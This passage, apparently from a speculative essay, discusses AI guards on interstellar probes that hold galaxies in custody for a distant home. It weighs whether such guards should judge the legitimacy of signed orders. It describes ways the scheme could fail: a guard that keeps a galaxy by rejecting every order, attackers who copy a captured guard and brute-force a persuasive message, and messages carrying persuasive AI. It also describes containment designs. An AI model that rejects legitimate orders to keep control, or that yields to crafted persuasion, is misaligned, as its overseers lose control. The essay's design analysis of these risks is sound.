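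The builders can instead copy the way each prime minister replaces the letters. Home could publish a current default in its public log and revise it as opinion changed. The default would then stay close to the decision people expected, so nobody would gain much from home's silence. A usurper might write a new default and then destroy the transmitter. To guard against this, the probe should accept a default only if it had stood unrevoked for the full waiting period before the silence began. The best plan seems to be to hold the galaxy for a very long time, then apply the last default that passed this test, releasing a little of the galaxy at a time in case contact with home resumes.

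### Why a guard might need judgement

One reported option in the letters leaves the decision to the commander, whose normal duties are much narrower. Heappey (2020), in *Nuclear Submarines*, told Parliament as a defence minister that the commander must confirm that an order to fire is properly authenticated, while legal advice contributes to the prime minister's decision to issue it. A superintelligent guard could also assess whether a validly signed decision about title was legitimate.

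Its best argument for doing so is that it might notice coercion. Suppose home's news broadcasts suddenly carry nothing but praise for one family, and then a title decision arrives that divides the galaxies among a thousand people nobody has heard of. If the thousand were secretly working for the family, the decision could still satisfy a fixed limit on any one party's share. A guard that had followed the news for five thousand years might be suspicious, although a usurper who expected this would try to keep the broadcasts normal.

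The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that distant stations will need some authority of their own, because a habitat can't pause its life support during a legal dispute. That is a good reason to give a habitat control of its air supply, but it gives little support to a custodian's right to choose owners, because a custodian rarely faces an emergency in which only the owner's identity matters.

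### When words change their meaning

A signature protects the words of a decision but not their meaning. In 1974 the British government changed its use of "billion" from a million million to a thousand million, the American meaning. If an official in London had signed a grant of "a billion stars" in 1900, a reader today would hand over a thousandth of what the official intended.

Over longer periods even common words disappear. The linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86% of its basic vocabulary every thousand years. Other linguists dispute that the rate is constant, but if it were, about 22% would remain after ten thousand years and fewer than one word in a million after a hundred thousand. A guard that had received home's broadcasts every year could learn each change as it happened. After a long gap, it would have to decipher the new language from the messages it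 was trying to authenticate.

People at home can avoid most of this by writing the decision in a fixed format that contains only galaxy numbers and the owners' keys. They would then have to understand an ancient format, but they could keep a working copy of the probe's software and run each draft through it to see what the probe would do before they signed. Key holders should use several independently built copies, because a single tampered copy could mislead them all, as the display at Bybit did.

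The rules the builders load at launch are harder to protect. A limit on how much one "person" may receive does little if people later merge their minds or run thousands of copies of themselves. Home could send a new definition, but a usurper could also send one that exempted him from the limit. The guard would need either good enough judgement to compare the new definition with the purpose of the old rule, or a definition detailed enough to cover technologies its builders had never seen.

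### Could stored minds supply the judgement?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Digital copies can correct one another's errors. An institution could also store whole minds, either AI systems or emulations of human brains, and consult them when a new case left the original instructions unclear. It could restart each mind from the same saved state, so the mind would not drift between consultations.

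The storage seems feasible. Suppose a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bits, each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the probe corrects every bit by majority vote once a year. With three copies, about three trillion errors would remain uncorrected over a billion years. With 21 copies, the expected number is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ if the errors are independent.

Even a perfectly preserved mind might be the wrong judge of decisions that custody leaves to later people. A panel of English landowners from 1700 might well have rejected a parliament elected by women and labourers as illegitimate. Stored minds would also know nothing that had happened since they were recorded, so whoever briefed them could influence the verdict.

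They might be more useful for narrower questions, such as what a word in the launch rules meant when the builders wrote it. Even then, the builders would need to consider whether waking the minds repeatedly for this was fair to them.

### What could go wrong with a guard that judges

If a guard may reject valid orders, it can keep the galaxy by rejecting all of them. People at home could not easily tell a guard that had honest doubts about every decision from one that wanted the galaxy for itself. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. Engineers might be able to prove that a program checks signatures correctly, but it is much harder to define "illegitimate decisions" precisely enough to prove that a program rejects them.

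Forethought also wants guards so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is well below one. With ten billion galaxies, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in ten billion, and nobody could test political judgement to that standard.

A message might also persuade the guard. Hippke and the physicist John Learned argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018) that nobody can be certain of making a complex message from an unknown sender safe to read on a computer. It might contain harmful code, or an AI that persuades its keepers to release it. They conclude that the only way to avoid all risk is to destroy such a message.

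Because a probe's legitimate senders are known in advance, a simple program can check each message's signature before the more intelligent guard reads the content. This protects the guard from strangers but not from usurpers who hold the real keys. It also keeps out some of the evidence that made the guard's judgement valuable, such as an unsigned plea from a key holder in hiding.

An attacker who captured a probe would find its guard much easier to persuade, because he could copy it and practise on the copy. If one carefully written message in a trillion would convince the guard, and he could test a million a second, he would find one in about 12 days. He could restart the guard after every failure, so it would have no record of his earlier attempts. The successful message would probably work on every identical guard.

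Varied designs seem clearly better for custodians than a single design. Forethought objects that with varied designs, at least one is more likely to be faulty, but this matters less for custody, where a faulty guard would usually lose only its own galaxy. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every probe uses the same design, there is a 1% chance of losing every galaxy. If the builders divide the probes equally among 100 designs, they will probably lose one or more groups, but the average loss is still 1% and the chance of losing every galaxy is negligible.

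### Letting judgement delay but not decide

The builders could require a valid signature on every order and let the guard only lengthen the wait before the probe acts. If an order looked suspicious, the guard could extend the wait from 100 years to 1,000. After that, the probe would have to obey unless the veto holders had revoked the order.

This gives an attacker much less to gain from persuading the guard. Someone without the keys gains nothing, because the guard can't approve an unsigned order. A usurper with the keys might persuade it not to be suspicious, but he would still have to wait the normal period. If he persuaded it to distrust a genuine order, he could delay the lawful owners by 900 years, which would waste very little of the galaxy.

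The earlier model of usurpations gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If legitimate veto holders take 50 years on average to recover their power, a false order has about a 13.5% chance of surviving a 100-year wait and almost no chance of surviving a 1,000-year wait. A guard that noticed 80% of false orders would cut the 100-year figure to about 2.7%. The real benefit could be smaller, because usurpers skilled enough to deceive the guard might also hold on to power for longer.

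Delaying genuine orders also adds risk, because it leaves more time for someone to capture the veto keys. At the earlier rate of one in 10,000 a year, an extra 900 years adds a risk of about 8.6%. If the guard wrongly delayed one genuine order in ten, the average added risk would be about 0.86%. With a 5% chance that a faction sends a false order, the guard would reduce the chance of theft by about 0.54 percentage points. On these invented figures, the guard is worthwhile only if a blocked decision is less than about 63% as bad as a stolen galaxy. That is probably true if home can recover the veto keys and try again, but a guard that treated every order as suspect would do more harm than good.

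The rule needs a firm limit on the total delay, or the guard could reject an order by postponing it forever. A corrected copy of an order should not give the guard another 900 years. Home's bulletins are quite likely to be interrupted during an extra wait of 900 years, so a gap should pause the count instead of restarting it.

No such rule can restrain a disloyal guard that controls the probe's machinery. British missile submarines have the same weakness. Gower explains that, because of the letters, their missiles have no locks that need a code from outside, and each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch them. Only the crew's training and loyalty prevent a launch without orders. A probe's builders could put the judge in a separate computer whose only output is a request for more time. A much simpler program would check the signatures, count the years and control the machinery.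 The judge could then be as intelligent as the builders liked, as long as it could not persuade or break into the simpler program.
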